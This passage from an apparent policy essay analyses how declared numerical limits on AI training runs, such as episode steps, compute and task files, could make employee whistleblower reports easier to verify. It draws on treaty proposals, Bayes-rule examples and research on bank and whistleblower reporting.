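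That does not prove the officials were rationalizing. Their reading may have been correct, and the objections inside the government suggest that the process allowed some dissent. A fair test is whether the officials would have accepted the same explanation from Russia or Iran if either had secretly built a model germ bomb and called it defensive. Critics of the projects doubted that they would have.

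### The dispute over gain-of-function research

The argument over gain-of-function research depended on how the term was defined. In its broad scientific sense, it covers any experiment that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and much of this work is routine. In 2017, the US Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework that required special review for a much narrower class of research, namely work "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use certain enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

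The distinction became a political issue in 2021, when Senator Rand Paul accused Anthony Fauci, then head of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, of having funded gain-of-function research at a laboratory in Wuhan. Fauci denied it, relying on the official definition. In May 2024 Lawrence Tabak, a senior official at the National Institutes of Health, told a congressional subcommittee that the answer depended on the definition. He said the agency had funded such research in the generic sense, which was not the sense that triggered regulation.

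The two sides were partly answering different questions. The government had written its narrow definition before the dispute began, so Fauci had not invented it to escape the accusation. Both facts count against calling his answer a rationalization. Paul had a political interest in using the broad definition, and using it did not show that anyone had broken the rule.

The institutional criticism is stronger. Under the framework, the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether to send it for special review. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the framework did not give agencies a standard for interpreting "reasonably anticipated". Staff who believed in a project therefore had to predict, with little guidance, whether it might be dangerous. A yes could delay or stop the project, so even honest staff could lean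 towards no.

### How to tell rationalization from honest disagreement

One objection is that "rationalization" may be just a label for an interpretation one dislikes. It accuses someone of a hidden motive, which is hard to refute, and critics have motives too. In Bicchieri and Chavez's game, receivers stood to lose from the coin toss, so their view of its fairness may have been as biased as the proposers'. The gap between the two groups shows that interests affected someone's judgment, but not whose judgment was right.

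A self-serving interpretation can also be correct. A company's lawyers may look for the reading that suits their client and find the one the legislators intended. Whether a reading is right depends on the rule's text and purpose. To judge whether people rationalized, an investigator can look for evidence of whether they would have read the rule the same way without a stake in the outcome.

The most direct evidence would come from giving some staff a description of their own project under their company's name, and giving other staff the same description under a competitor's name. If both groups classify it the same way, the interpretation probably does not depend on the company's interest. Konow's control group similarly showed how people divide the money when they have never had a stake.

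Timing is weaker evidence. An interpretation of a rule deserves more trust if the company wrote it down before it had a project to defend. OpenAI's explanation of its safeguards rule, by contrast, appeared with GPT-5.3-Codex. But people often notice an ambiguity only when they have to apply the rule to a real case, so a late clarification proves little by itself.

Outsiders can check consistency more easily. If a company tells customers its product is an autonomous agent and tells the regulator it is a tool, at least one description is probably self-serving. If it interprets "long" broadly when complaining about a rival and narrowly when reporting on itself, at least one of those interpretations is probably self-serving too.

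*Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) describes an experiment that gave participants messages that should not change an unbiased reasoner's beliefs. Participants whose beliefs moved in a consistent direction were therefore probably reasoning from a motive. As the title suggests, people do not always lean towards the answer that would please them. An employee who fears AI, for example, might be too quick to classify a coding assistant as an agent.

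An engineer could try the role reversal by writing a short description of the project without the company's name and asking what she would think if a rival were doing it. This takes little effort and reveals no secrets. It would work best if she wrote "three hours with nobody watching" instead of "extended sessions", because the vaguer phrase would let her reach the answer she already preferred.

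## Which features of a training run could be declared as numbers

Legislators could also use numbers to leave less room for convenient interpretations. Instead of forbidding "long" episodes, they could set a maximum length or require each company to declare its own figures before training starts and keep to them.

Some arms treaties set numerical limits, which people can check without judging anyone's purpose. In 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues cite that agreement as a precedent for the limits in their draft treaty, and write that numerical caps prevent disputes over what words mean.

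A declarable quantity is a measurable feature of a training run, such as the maximum number of steps in an episode, that a developer can state in advance and others can compare with the run. A regulator could set one maximum for all developers, hold each developer to its own declaration, or do both by approving only declarations under a legal limit.

Under a general prohibition, an engineer working on the coding assistant has to decide whether it is an agent. If her company has filed a declaration, she can instead compare it with the log of the run, and a colleague with the same two documents should reach the same answer. A reviewer still has to judge whether the declared training is acceptable, but can do that before the run begins.

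### What makes a quantity worth declaring

A useful quantity has to be measurable, so that two people who examine the same run get the same figure. Ordinary staff have to be able to see it, because a number that only executives know will produce few reports. It should be hard to alter without leaving a trace. It should also relate to agency, meaning how much the model does without a person deciding, or staff will report mismatches that have nothing to do with agents.

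A precise number is useful only if what it counts is clearly defined. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies publish how they divide their computing among different kinds of work, perhaps every two weeks, and that outside auditors check the figures. In their example, a company spends 64 per cent of its computing on research that makes models more capable and 19 per cent on serving customers. They want companies to reduce the research share, and in an accompanying blog post they roughly estimate that capping it at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by a year.

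The 15 per cent figure is exact, but it applies to any computing that has any positive effect on capabilities, a category that Dean and Larsen concede is hard to define precisely and has many edge cases. They argue that the exact boundary matters little, provided a company cannot use the exempt computing to make its models much more capable. That may be good enough for an auditor estimating a company's total, who can tolerate a few errors. But an engineer who has to classify one project would be as unsure what counts as "capabilities" as what counts as an "agent".

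### Seven candidates

The table compares seven quantities that a company could declare. Its last column refers to the invented company's coding assistant, which begins as autocomplete (stage 1), then writes whole programs in one response (2), runs tests and retries (3), fixes issues in a repository (4), works across several context windows (5) and does general office work (6).

| Quantity | Who in the company sees it | Where the record is | What it misses | Which stages it separates |
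|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total training FLOP | Staff who plan and schedule runs | Chip-hours in the scheduling system | What the model learns to do | None reliably |
| Computing spent on reinforcement learning | The reinforcement learning team and schedulers | Chip-hours, labelled by type of job | Whether episodes are short or long; agents that learn by imitation | Stage 1 from the rest |
| Maximum steps, tokens or hours per episode | Anyone who can open the settings or the run log | Settings file and episode log | The kind of work; agents that learn by imitation or that a scaffold creates | Steps separate 2, 3 and 4; hours help to separate 4 and 5 |
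| Number and type of environments | Staff who build, buy or load training tasks | Task files | How long the model works alone | Stage 6 from 4 and 5 |
| Network or computer access | Infrastructure and security staff | Settings of the isolated computers; network logs | Office work in simulated applications | 2, 3 and 4; stage 6 only if it uses live websites |
| Share of code in the training data | The data team | List of datasets with token counts | Anything the model learns from other data | None in a useful order |
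| Size of the chip cluster | Data-centre and purchasing staff | Inventories and invoices | What the chips are doing | None |

### Total FLOP and the size of the cluster

The draft treaty contains the most detailed numbers. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and any post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Post-training here means any training after a model's first large run, including any further training of models that existed before the treaty. Inspectors from the United States and China would have to approve in writing any run above 10²² FLOP, and the treaty's technical body could monitor it. Smaller runs would need no approval.

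The treaty also requires any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity based on a widely used Nvidia chip. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Three ordinary servers with eight chips each, in the same building, would be over the limit.

The limits on chips and on FLOP fit together. An H100 can perform up to 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the precision the treaty uses. The time that 16 of them need for 10²² operations is therefore:

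$$\frac{10^{22}}{16 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14}} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{5} \text{ seconds} \approx 7 \text{ days}$$

At the same speed, 10²³ operations would take about ten weeks and 10²⁴ about two years. Real runs are slower because chips spend time waiting for data. On the largest unmonitored cluster, a banned run of the biggest kind would therefore be impractically slow, but a banned post-training run would be feasible.

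These quantities are fairly easy to measure. Purchasing staff can count chips, and schedulers can add up chip-hours. A declaration would still have to state how they were measured. Scher and colleagues specify how to treat different levels of numerical precision, but a company should also say whether it counts the operations its chips performed or the most they could have performed in the time. Those totals might differ by a factor of several. An engineer on one team may see only her own jobs, not the total for the run.

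FLOP limits cap the scale of training and do not distinguish tools from agents. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training by what the finished model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they use computing as "an available proxy". In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) similarly describe the size of a pre-training run as "sometimes a proxy for risk".

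A rough calculation with invented figures shows how poorly FLOP tracks agency. Suppose a company takes an existing model with 100 billion parameters and trains it on 60,000 episodes of repairing software, averaging 30,000 tokens each. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per parameter to produce a token and about six to learn from it. The run therefore uses:

$$60{,}000 \times 30{,}000 \times 8 \times 10^{11} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP}$$

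That is about a seventh of the level at which monitoring begins, yet the run could turn a model that writes code in a single response into a stage 4 coding agent. Training gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the level at which the treaty bans training. A company could not train a new model with that much compute, even to sell as autocomplete, but it could run the much smaller agent training without telling anybody, unless the treaty's separate restrictions on research covered the project.

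The treaty's thresholds measure scale because its drafters were trying to prevent superintelligence, for which scale is a more relevant measure. A tools-only rule therefore could not reuse them unchanged. Baker and colleagues point out more generally that inspectors may be able to verify that a developer stayed under a limit, but somebody else still has to work out whether the limit serves its purpose.

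The treaty presumes that any project exceeding its training limits without authorization aims to create superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developers intended. A tools-only rule might borrow this approach and presume that a company exceeding some limit was building an agent. That would be fairer if the limit measured something closer to agency than FLOP is.

Inspectors cannot tell from a cluster's size what a company is training, but knowing the size helps them check whether the declared runs account for all the computing. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which a data centre records its chips' activities, lets others verify the records, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Suppose a cluster of 64 chips has 10,752 chip-hours in a week, and verified records account for 10,000 of them. The remaining 752 are not enough for a hidden run that needs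 2,000. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every restriction on AI development depends on such accounting, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors.

A newer proposal would measure capability more directly. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called on developers to agree on common limits, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. He would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but he did not say what the first limit should be. Mint's *Explained* lists weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledged, including that step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. Training a model to use a shell or a browser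 also comes after pre-training, so a perplexity limit would probably miss the move from stage 2 to stage 6.

Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but ...* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This makes each token easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit.

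### Computing spent on reinforcement learning

Declaring how much computing goes into reinforcement learning would separate stage 1, where the model only imitates examples, from the later stages, but it would do little else. A company could use a lot of computing to train a model to write better programs in one response, and then use less to teach the same model to work alone in a repository.

The records for this quantity need a careful definition. Dean and Larsen want companies to log every research job with its owner, chip type, chip-hours, time window, code and datasets. The log would also link each job to any others it started and, if an AI agent launched it, to that agent. But they count a model's attempts during reinforcement learning as "internal inference", a category that covers a company's own use of its models, including staff use of coding assistants.

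Suppose that in a reinforcement learning run, the model's attempts at tasks take 7,000 chip-hours and adjusting the model takes 3,000. One employee could honestly report 10,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning and another 3,000. If the declaration says that attempts count, both will report 10,000.

The proposed log has no column for episode length or for the tools a model may use. It does record the code, so an auditor could look these up there, but a tools-only rule would work better if companies logged them separately.

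### Limits on an episode

Episode length is the quantity most closely related to agency. An ordinary engineer can usually find it, because the maximum number of steps is typically set in a settings file. Software teams generally keep such files in version control, which records who changed each line and when, so an unannounced change would leave a trace.

A limit on steps separates stages 2, 3 and 4 well. Its weakness is the definition of a step, because Zhang and colleagues let a whole script of commands count as one.

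A single limit would also affect some tasks more than others. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) describes an experiment that trained separate models with limits from 10 to 80 steps. Raising the limit stopped helping at a higher point on AppWorld, where the model coordinates several applications, than on a simpler test of calling software functions. A low legal limit might therefore have little effect on simple tool use and more on the complicated work that a tools-only rule is meant to prevent. But the experiment covered only two sets of tasks, and commercial coding agents may take hundreds of steps.

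Some developers may not know the limit in advance. *Elastic Horizon* also presents a method that adjusts the limit during training according to how long the successful attempts are. The limit rose when it started at 10 steps and fell when it started at 50. A company using this method could declare a maximum that the software would never exceed and log the longest episode afterwards, but it could not truthfully declare one working limit.

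Tokens are easier to count than steps but less useful. Some single responses in the training at Amazon were far longer than the average agent episode, so a token limit strict enough to stop the agent training would have stopped the single-response training first.

Hours are the hardest to disguise by combining steps, because a script of fifty commands still takes time to run. They are also closest to what most people mean by a model working alone. But the same episode takes longer on slower chips or with slower tests, so a company that upgraded its hardware could fit more work into an hour. Declaring both steps and hours would partly offset the weakness of each.

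The declaration would need to define an episode as the whole task. Otherwise, a team at stage 5 could count each context window as a separate episode. Even then, limits on episode length would not distinguish stage 6 from stage 4. A model that takes 40 steps to update customer records has a shorter episode than one that takes 200 to fix a bug, but the first is closer to a general agent.

### Environments and access

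A list of environments would help with that gap, because training can move from software repair to office work with little more than new task files. The people who build, buy or load those tasks would notice the change.

The number of environments is a poor measure by itself, because one team might count a simulated office with 500 tasks as one environment and another might count it as 500. The type of environment is more informative, but classifying it requires judgment. For example, a task in which the model writes a formula to reconcile two spreadsheets could be classified as software or office work.

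A company could avoid both problems by listing the task files themselves. For each file, software can compute a fingerprint, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone edits the contents. An engineer could then check whether the files in the run match the list without deciding whether a spreadsheet is office work, because the reviewer who approved the list would already have decided that.

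Access to a computer or network is easy to declare as a yes-or-no answer for each tool. In stage 2, the model doesn't need to control a computer. Stage 3 needs a program to run tests, and stage 4 needs a shell. Security staff usually set these permissions, and network logs would show most unauthorized connections.

Network access is less useful for identifying stage 6. A company can train a general agent in simulated applications, as the researchers at Amazon did, and a simulated office could run without an internet connection. The company could therefore truthfully declare "no network access" while training a model to send emails and edit records. The declaration should list the applications the model uses as well as its network access.

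### The share of code

Scher suggests that an agreement might allow no more than 5 per cent of a model's training data to be coding tokens. He would combine this with a maximum score on tests of AI research ability. He aims to prevent developers from creating models that could automate AI research after a treaty has restricted it.

The limit would work almost backwards for a tools-only rule. If it applied to each run separately, the company would break it at stage 1, because the autocomplete model learns almost entirely from code. An agent that learned office work from emails, calendars and web pages might stay below it.

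If the limit applied to all of a model's training data together, the later stages would hardly change the measured share. Suppose a model has been trained on 10 trillion tokens, 4 per cent of them code. Fine-tuning it on another 10 billion tokens, all code, raises the share to only 4.1 per cent. Yet Xie and colleagues found that a much smaller dataset can change what a model does.

Staff would also have to agree on what counts as code. Shell commands, spreadsheet formulas, web-page formatting and the structured messages that call a tool are borderline cases. Scher suggests that software could classify the data. Two programs might give different figures for the same dataset, such as 4.8 and 5.3 per cent code, so the rule would have to name the program. Data teams could then compare its result with the declaration, but few other employees could.

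### Registering a plan before the run

A declaration is useful only if the company files it before it knows how the run will turn out. Scher recommends pre-registration, in which organizations working close to prohibited research submit their plans to the authorities for review. This would mainly prevent accidental violations, but it would also leave fewer excuses. If prohibited research still took place, Scher writes, either the authorities had misclassified the plan or somebody had evaded registration, which would itself be a flagrant violation.

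If the engineer's company registered the project accurately and a reviewer approved it, the reviewer is responsible for any mistake about whether it is an agent. If the company never registered it, she can report the missing registration without first deciding what counts as an agent.

Scher's two explanations don't cover a run that departs from an approved plan, perhaps because somebody mistyped a setting. They also depend on how specific the plan is. A reviewer might approve a project to "improve reliability on longer programming tasks", and almost any later run would fit that description. If the plan included the step limit, the hours and the task files, staff could check whether the company ran the training the reviewer approved.

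The draft treaty would require much of this detail. Before any run above 10²² FLOP, a government would give the treaty's technical body all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The technical body would approve a set of small changes in advance, and would learn of any that the developer made during the run. Inspectors could normally find the episode limits in the code, but they would see only the runs above the FLOP threshold. Under a tools-only rule, companies might instead have to register every reinforcement learning run with more than, say, ten steps per episode. The trigger for registration also needs to be clear-cut, or employees would be unsure which projects their company should have registered.

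Scher acknowledges that reviewers would find it hard to predict what a piece of research will lead to. Existing review systems, such as ethics boards for studies on people and government review of clinical trials, are slow. He expects automation could make review much faster, though an automated reviewer would need a workable definition of an agent too.

Numbers could also strengthen another of Scher's suggestions, that several employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no restricted research is active or planned. He regards this as easy to implement but ineffective against a highly competent violator. Many employees at a large company could not honestly sign such a broad statement, but they could more easily sign one saying that no run they worked on had exceeded its declared limits.

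### A worked declaration

Suppose a tools-only rule requires companies to register every reinforcement learning run with more than ten steps per episode, and to file an amendment before exceeding any declared figure. The rule and numbers are invented. On 1 March, the company with the coding assistant registers run 17, which is meant to make the assistant better at fixing bugs. A reviewer approves it, and everyone on the project receives a copy. Training lasts from 8 to 13 March.

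| Item | Declaration, 1 March | Run log, 8 to 13 March |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | 16 H100 chips | 16 H100 chips |
| Computing, including the model's attempts | Up to 2,000 chip-hours | 1,900 chip-hours |
| Steps per episode | Up to 100 | Up to 100 in rounds 1 to 20; up to 400 in rounds 21 to 60 |
| Longest episode | 30 minutes | 30 minutes in rounds 1 to 20; 2 hours 10 minutes in rounds 21 to 60 |
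| Task files | 400 software repairs, with fingerprints | The same 400 files |
| Access | Shell on an isolated computer, no network | Shell on an isolated computer, no network |

Even at full speed, 2,000 chip-hours come to about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the draft treaty's monitoring threshold. The cluster is also just small enough to need no monitoring. Anyone who checked only the scale of the run would conclude that the company had kept its word.

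The engineer who maintains the routine that condenses the model's history is not on the training team. She notices that the routine ran thousands of times during run 17, although episodes of 100 steps should rarely have filled the context window. She sees in the run log that the episode limit rose to 400 steps after round 20. The version-control system shows who changed the setting and when. She checks the register and finds no amendment.

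She can now write, "The declared maximum for Run 17 was 100 steps. The log shows up to 400 from round 21, and the register contains no amendment." She could still be wrong if the log is mislabelled or the register is out of date, but these are factual questions, and she can name the document that would settle each one.

The engineer doesn't have to decide whether longer episodes change the product. Her manager may explain that some bugs need them, and he may sincerely believe that they make no real difference. He could be right, and a reviewer might have approved 400 steps if the company had asked. But his explanation is a reason to file an amendment, and the company did not file one.

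The mismatch does not prove that the company was building an agent. The comparison also depends on what the company declared. If the company had registered 400 steps and three hours from the start and the reviewer had approved them, the engineer would have found no mismatch, even if she was convinced the assistant had become an agent.

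## Whether declared limits make a report easier to believe

The engineer's note about run 17 would go to an official who has never met her and cannot open the company's logs. The official has to judge how likely she is to be right before demanding records or asking two governments to approve an inspection.

A report's credibility is how much it should change the mind of someone who cannot see inside the laboratory. It depends on how often staff send such reports when a company has broken the rule, compared with when it has complied. A report from an honest and careful employee can therefore deserve little weight if equally honest and careful people at compliant companies often send the same one.

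### An example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Let $V$ mean that a project breaks the rule and $R$ that somebody reports it. The chance of a violation, given a report, is:

$$P(V \mid R) = \frac{P(R \mid V)\,P(V)}{P(R \mid V)\,P(V) + P(R \mid \text{not } V)\,P(\text{not } V)}$$

The numerator is the share of all projects that break the rule and draw a report. The denominator is that share plus the share of all projects that comply but draw a report.

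Suppose 2 per cent of projects break the rule. Under a general prohibition, staff report 30 per cent of the violations, but they also report 6 per cent of the compliant projects because they disagree about what an agent is. Under a declared limit, they report 50 per cent of the violations and only 0.5 per cent of the compliant projects. The table applies these invented figures to 1,000 projects, of which 20 break the rule.

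| | General prohibition | Declared limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reports about the 20 violations | 6 | 10 |
| Reports about the 980 compliant projects | about 59 | about 5 |
| Chance that a report is right | about 9% | about 67% |

Under the general prohibition, staff are five times as likely to report a violation as they are to report a compliant project. But compliant projects outnumber violations by 49 to 1, so more than nine in ten reports are wrong.

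The calculation is quicker with odds. Before any report, the odds of a violation are 1 to 49. A report under the general prohibition multiplies them by 5 (30 divided by 6), which gives 5 to 49. A report under the declared limit multiplies them by 100, which gives 100 to 49.

### Which assumptions matter

Most of the improvement comes from the fall in mistaken reports, so declared limits can make a report easier to believe even if they don't make staff more willing to report violations. If the declared limit raised the reporting of violations from 30 to 50 per cent but left mistaken reports at 6 per cent, a report would imply only a 15 per cent chance of a violation. If it cut mistaken reports to 0.5 per cent but left the reporting of violations at 30 per cent, the chance would be 55 per cent.

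But nobody has measured the 0.5 per cent rate of false reports. Staff could misread a log, consult an out-of-date register or confuse two runs with similar names. If such errors led them to report 3 per cent of compliant projects, the chance that a report is correct would fall from 67 to about 25 per cent. Untidy records would therefore make employees' reports less believable, even if the company didn't intend that.

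The chance that a report is correct also depends on the share of projects that break the rule. If that share were 0.2 per cent, a report would have a 17 per cent chance of being correct under the declared limit and a 1 per cent chance under the general prohibition. The limit would still make reports much more believable, but most would be wrong under either rule.

The two percentages in the table also describe different things, because a company that exceeds its own figure is not necessarily building an agent. If a third of the companies that exceeded their figures were building agents, the chance that a reported company was building one would be roughly 22 per cent. That is more than twice the 9 per cent under the general prohibition, but far below the table's 67 per cent.

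### When two people report the same project

If two engineers independently report the same project under the general prohibition, the second report multiplies the odds by five again, to 25 to 49, a probability of about 34 per cent. Independence requires that, among projects of the same legal status, one engineer's decision to report does not make the other's more likely.

Colleagues will rarely meet that condition. Suppose both engineers learned from the same colleague that "long" means anything over an hour, and both know that episodes last three hours. If the authority would have accepted three hours, they are both wrong for the same reason. If one always reports when the other does, the second report adds nothing and the chance stays at 9 per cent. Suppose instead that, among projects the first engineer has reported, the second also reports 65 per cent of violations and 50 per cent of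 compliant projects. Her report multiplies the odds by only 1.3, and the chance rises to about 12 per cent.

Even with a declared limit, two people who rely on the same mislabelled log would make the same mistake. The official could then look for another record, such as the number of times the compaction routine ran. If the two people instead shared a reading of "long", the official would have to find people who had learned the rule somewhere else.

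Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, identify another problem with counting accusers. They model a person who may abuse several others, each of whom can report it. When the punishment on conviction is large relative to what the abuser gains, each victim has more reason to report if the others do. The reports then partly reflect victims' guesses about whether the others will report, and can become almost worthless as evidence. Pei and Strulovici suggest lighter punishment as one remedy.

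An authority that closed a company after, say, five vague complaints could create the same motive to wait for others. But part of the model fits AI companies poorly. In the model, an abuser who has harmed one person has a reason not to harm a second, so one true accusation makes another less likely to be true. Engineers on the same training run mostly see the same conduct, so one true report probably makes another more likely to be true.

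### An experiment with unfounded reports

Some employees may report a project they know to be compliant. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider studied this in *Whistleblower Protection* (2020), a laboratory experiment with 648 participants, nearly all students at the University of Hamburg. In each round, an employer chose whether to break a rule for profit at a third person's expense, and an employee chose whether to ask a prosecutor to investigate. The prosecutor saw only whether a report had arrived, and lost money by investigating an innocent employer. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee.

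Employers earned more by replacing their less productive employees, so those employees had a reason to seek protection whatever the employer had done. The researchers varied how easy protection was to get.

| | No protection | Protection for anyone who reports | Protection only if an investigation finds misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that reflected real misbehaviour | 71% | 58% | 76% |
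| Reports that led to an investigation | 93% | 65% | 79% |

When any report brought protection, employees reported more real misbehaviour, but less productive employees also reported 81 per cent of innocent employers, up from 23 per cent. Prosecutors responded by investigating fewer reports, and the share of misbehaviour that went undetected rose from 29 per cent without protection to 38 per cent.

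Requiring proof of misbehaviour removed most of the unfounded reports, but prosecutors still investigated less often than they had without whistleblower protection. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that the prosecutors may have underestimated how informative the reports had become. Officials who are used to vague complaints about agents might also discount a precise one, at least until they have seen how precise complaints turn out.

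The participants always knew whether their employer had broken the rule, so nobody reported by mistake. Employers broke it in roughly 40 to 50 per cent of rounds in the first two conditions. If only 2 per cent of employers had broken it and participants had reported at the same rates, about 7 per cent of reports would have been correct without protection and 3 per cent with it. In real workplaces, reporting an innocent employer usually has a downside for the employee, and Mechtenberg and colleagues expect fewer unfounded claims there than in their experiment.

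They do not recommend making employees wait for proof. They cite a German geriatric nurse who was fired after truthfully reporting her employer. Several German courts upheld her dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favor. Declared limits might bring some of the benefit of requiring proof with a shorter wait, since an official with the log and the declaration could confirm or reject a report about run 17 fairly quickly. The law could keep protecting anyone with a reasonable belief in the meantime.

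Confirming reports quickly can discourage people from making them. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, analyse a setting in which the accused can threaten to retaliate if an inspection follows. If the authority inspects whenever it receives a report and never otherwise, the accused can infer from any inspection that someone has reported. This makes the threat more effective, and people stop reporting. The authority does better if its inspections depend less closely on reports.

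For a tools-only rule, that would mean inspecting some companies that nobody has reported. Inspectors could do this quickly if they only had to compare a random sample of logs with their declarations, and an inspection of run 17 would then not suggest that the engineer had reported it. Random inspections for "agents" would take far longer, because inspectors would have to judge the whole project each time.

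### What banks report

American banks have decades of experience with both numerical and general reporting triggers. They must generally file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits more than $10,000 in cash. They must also file a suspicious activity report if they identify a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more, which requires someone to decide what looks suspicious.

Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, modelled banks that face fines for failing to report money laundering. If the fines are excessive, banks protect themselves by reporting less suspicious transactions too. This makes the serious cases harder for investigators to pick out, so more reports can give them less information.

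A tools-only rule could have the same effect if it punished staff for failing to report an agent. Suppose penalties raised the share of violations that staff reported from 30 to 60 per cent, but also led them to report 30 per cent of compliant projects to be safe. In the earlier example, the chance that a report was right would fall from 9 to about 4 per cent.

Pressure does not always have this effect. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after on-site inspections. Inspected banks filed more suspicious transaction reports, especially if the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. This may be because an inspector can examine how a bank reaches its decisions, while a fine only penalizes the failure to report.

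A numerical limit can be easy to apply and still produce reports of little use to investigators, as the cash reports show. According to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), law enforcement agencies accessed only about 5.4 per cent of the cash reports in the Treasury's main portal from 2014 to 2023. Inflation had also made the limit much less meaningful. GAO calculated that the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if adjusted for inflation, and that the adjustment would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 per cent in every year since 2014.

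A bank's report of a cash deposit over $10,000 is strong evidence that the deposit happened but weak evidence of crime, because many shops and restaurants lawfully make deposits that large. A report that run 17 exceeded its declared limit of 100 steps could also be weak evidence of wrongdoing if honest projects often needed more. But the company had told a reviewer what it would do and could have amended the limit, whereas a bank customer never promised to deposit less than $10,000. An unexplained breach of the company's own declaration is therefore more informative than a large deposit, provided that amendments are easy to file.

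GAO cites a Treasury analysis which found that doubling the thresholds for both kinds of bank report would have reduced cash reports by 65 per cent in 2018, but suspicious activity reports by only 21 per cent. A regulator can largely control how many reports a numerical limit produces, while the number of suspicious activity reports depends much more on the banks' judgment. There is little good data on which kind helps investigators more for each hour they spend. According to MeriTalk, GAO found that law enforcement agencies usually do not track how useful suspicious activity reports are.

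### The work of sorting reports

The US Securities and Exchange Commission received 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024 and paid awards to 47 whistleblowers. Those figures give an idea of how much its staff must sort through, but the other tips were not necessarily false. The Commission pays only after it has collected money, so many of the awards probably concern tips from earlier years. A true tip earns nothing if the Commission already knew about the problem or lacked the staff to pursue it. One person can also send many tips.

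Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office have enough staff and money for "tip-sifting", partly because handling tips well helps to attract more of them. The quality of the tips also affects how much staff time the office needs. If each report in the invented example takes 40 hours to assess, staff would spend about 2,600 hours finding six violations under the general prohibition, and about 600 hours finding ten under the declared limit. The gap would probably be wider in practice, since comparing a log with a declaration should take less time than deciding whether a project is an agent.

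### Letting employees check the declaration

An engineer can compare a run with its declaration only if she can see both. The engineer on run 17 received a copy of the declaration. Under an international agreement, though, a company might give its declaration only to the verifiers, so its staff might never learn what it had claimed. Baker and colleagues propose that employees be able to view some of their employer's claims in confidence.

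In one fairly simple proposal for letting employees check a company's claims, the company loads the relevant claims, such as training code and the division of computing among projects, onto a personal computer. The employee reads the parts that concern her own work while a company representative and one of the verifiers supervise. Neither can see the screen, so the company cannot tell which parts she is reading and the verifiers do not learn its secrets. The verifiers can also take a digital fingerprint of the claims to check that the company showed its staff and the inspectors the same ones.

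Verifiers could also ask employees questions whose answers should match the declaration, and it seems better to do so before showing them the declaration. If an engineer who has not yet seen the declared limit of 100 steps says that episodes ran to about 400, she cannot have invented a figure to contradict the declaration or talked herself into one that agrees with it. Baker and colleagues also point out that an employee may know something inconsistent with the declaration without being aware of any violation. If the company had kept the declaration from the engineer, she might have thought nothing of 400 steps.

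Visiting the verifiers could expose an informant. Baker and colleagues suggest that the company regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the verifiers have secured, and that every visit last the same time, so that someone with a complaint would look like everyone else. The largest suppliers have around 100,000 staff, so the visits would have to concentrate on the people most likely to know something.

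Financial rewards could tempt an employee to make a false allegation. Baker and colleagues would discourage this by paying only when investigators can independently confirm the claim. A wrong number is usually easier to confirm than a wrong purpose, so an engineer who truthfully reports a wrong number would also have a better chance of being paid.

### Signed statements from several employees

Scher proposes regular compliance statements signed by, for example, five or more people. He models them on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executives and chief financial officers of American public companies to certify their financial reports, with criminal penalties for false statements.

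Five signatures are much better evidence if each person signs for something she has seen. If all five sign that the company is "not developing agents" because the same manager told them so, the official learns only what the manager thinks. A purchasing officer could instead sign for the number of chips, a security engineer for network access, and a member of the training team for the length of the longest episode. One mistaken belief could not easily make all of those statements wrong.

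Refusing to sign a statement is also more informative when the statement is specific. An employee might decline to sign a broad statement about agents because she was wary of the word "agent". If she declined to sign a statement that run 17 stayed within 100 steps, an inspector would have a good reason to open the log.

Personal penalties could bring back the problem Takáts described, with signatories reporting every trivial discrepancy to protect themselves. A rule could limit this by punishing only knowingly false statements and letting staff correct small errors without consequences.

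### Forged logs and partial knowledge

A company determined to cheat could edit the log of run 17 to show a maximum of 100 steps, and an engineer who compared only the two documents would find nothing wrong. Scher suggests that high-risk organisations might have to keep a cryptographically signed ledger of their code for later audits. A signed record makes later changes hard to hide, but it does not help if somebody enters a false figure to begin with.

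In discussing financial audits, Baker and colleagues observe that forging documents is harder where whistleblower programmes exist, because more people could contradict the forgery. To deceive the engineer on run 17, the company would have had to alter both the training log and the counts from her compaction routine. It might also have had to alter the chip-hours and the version-control history, and each change could involve another person who might talk.

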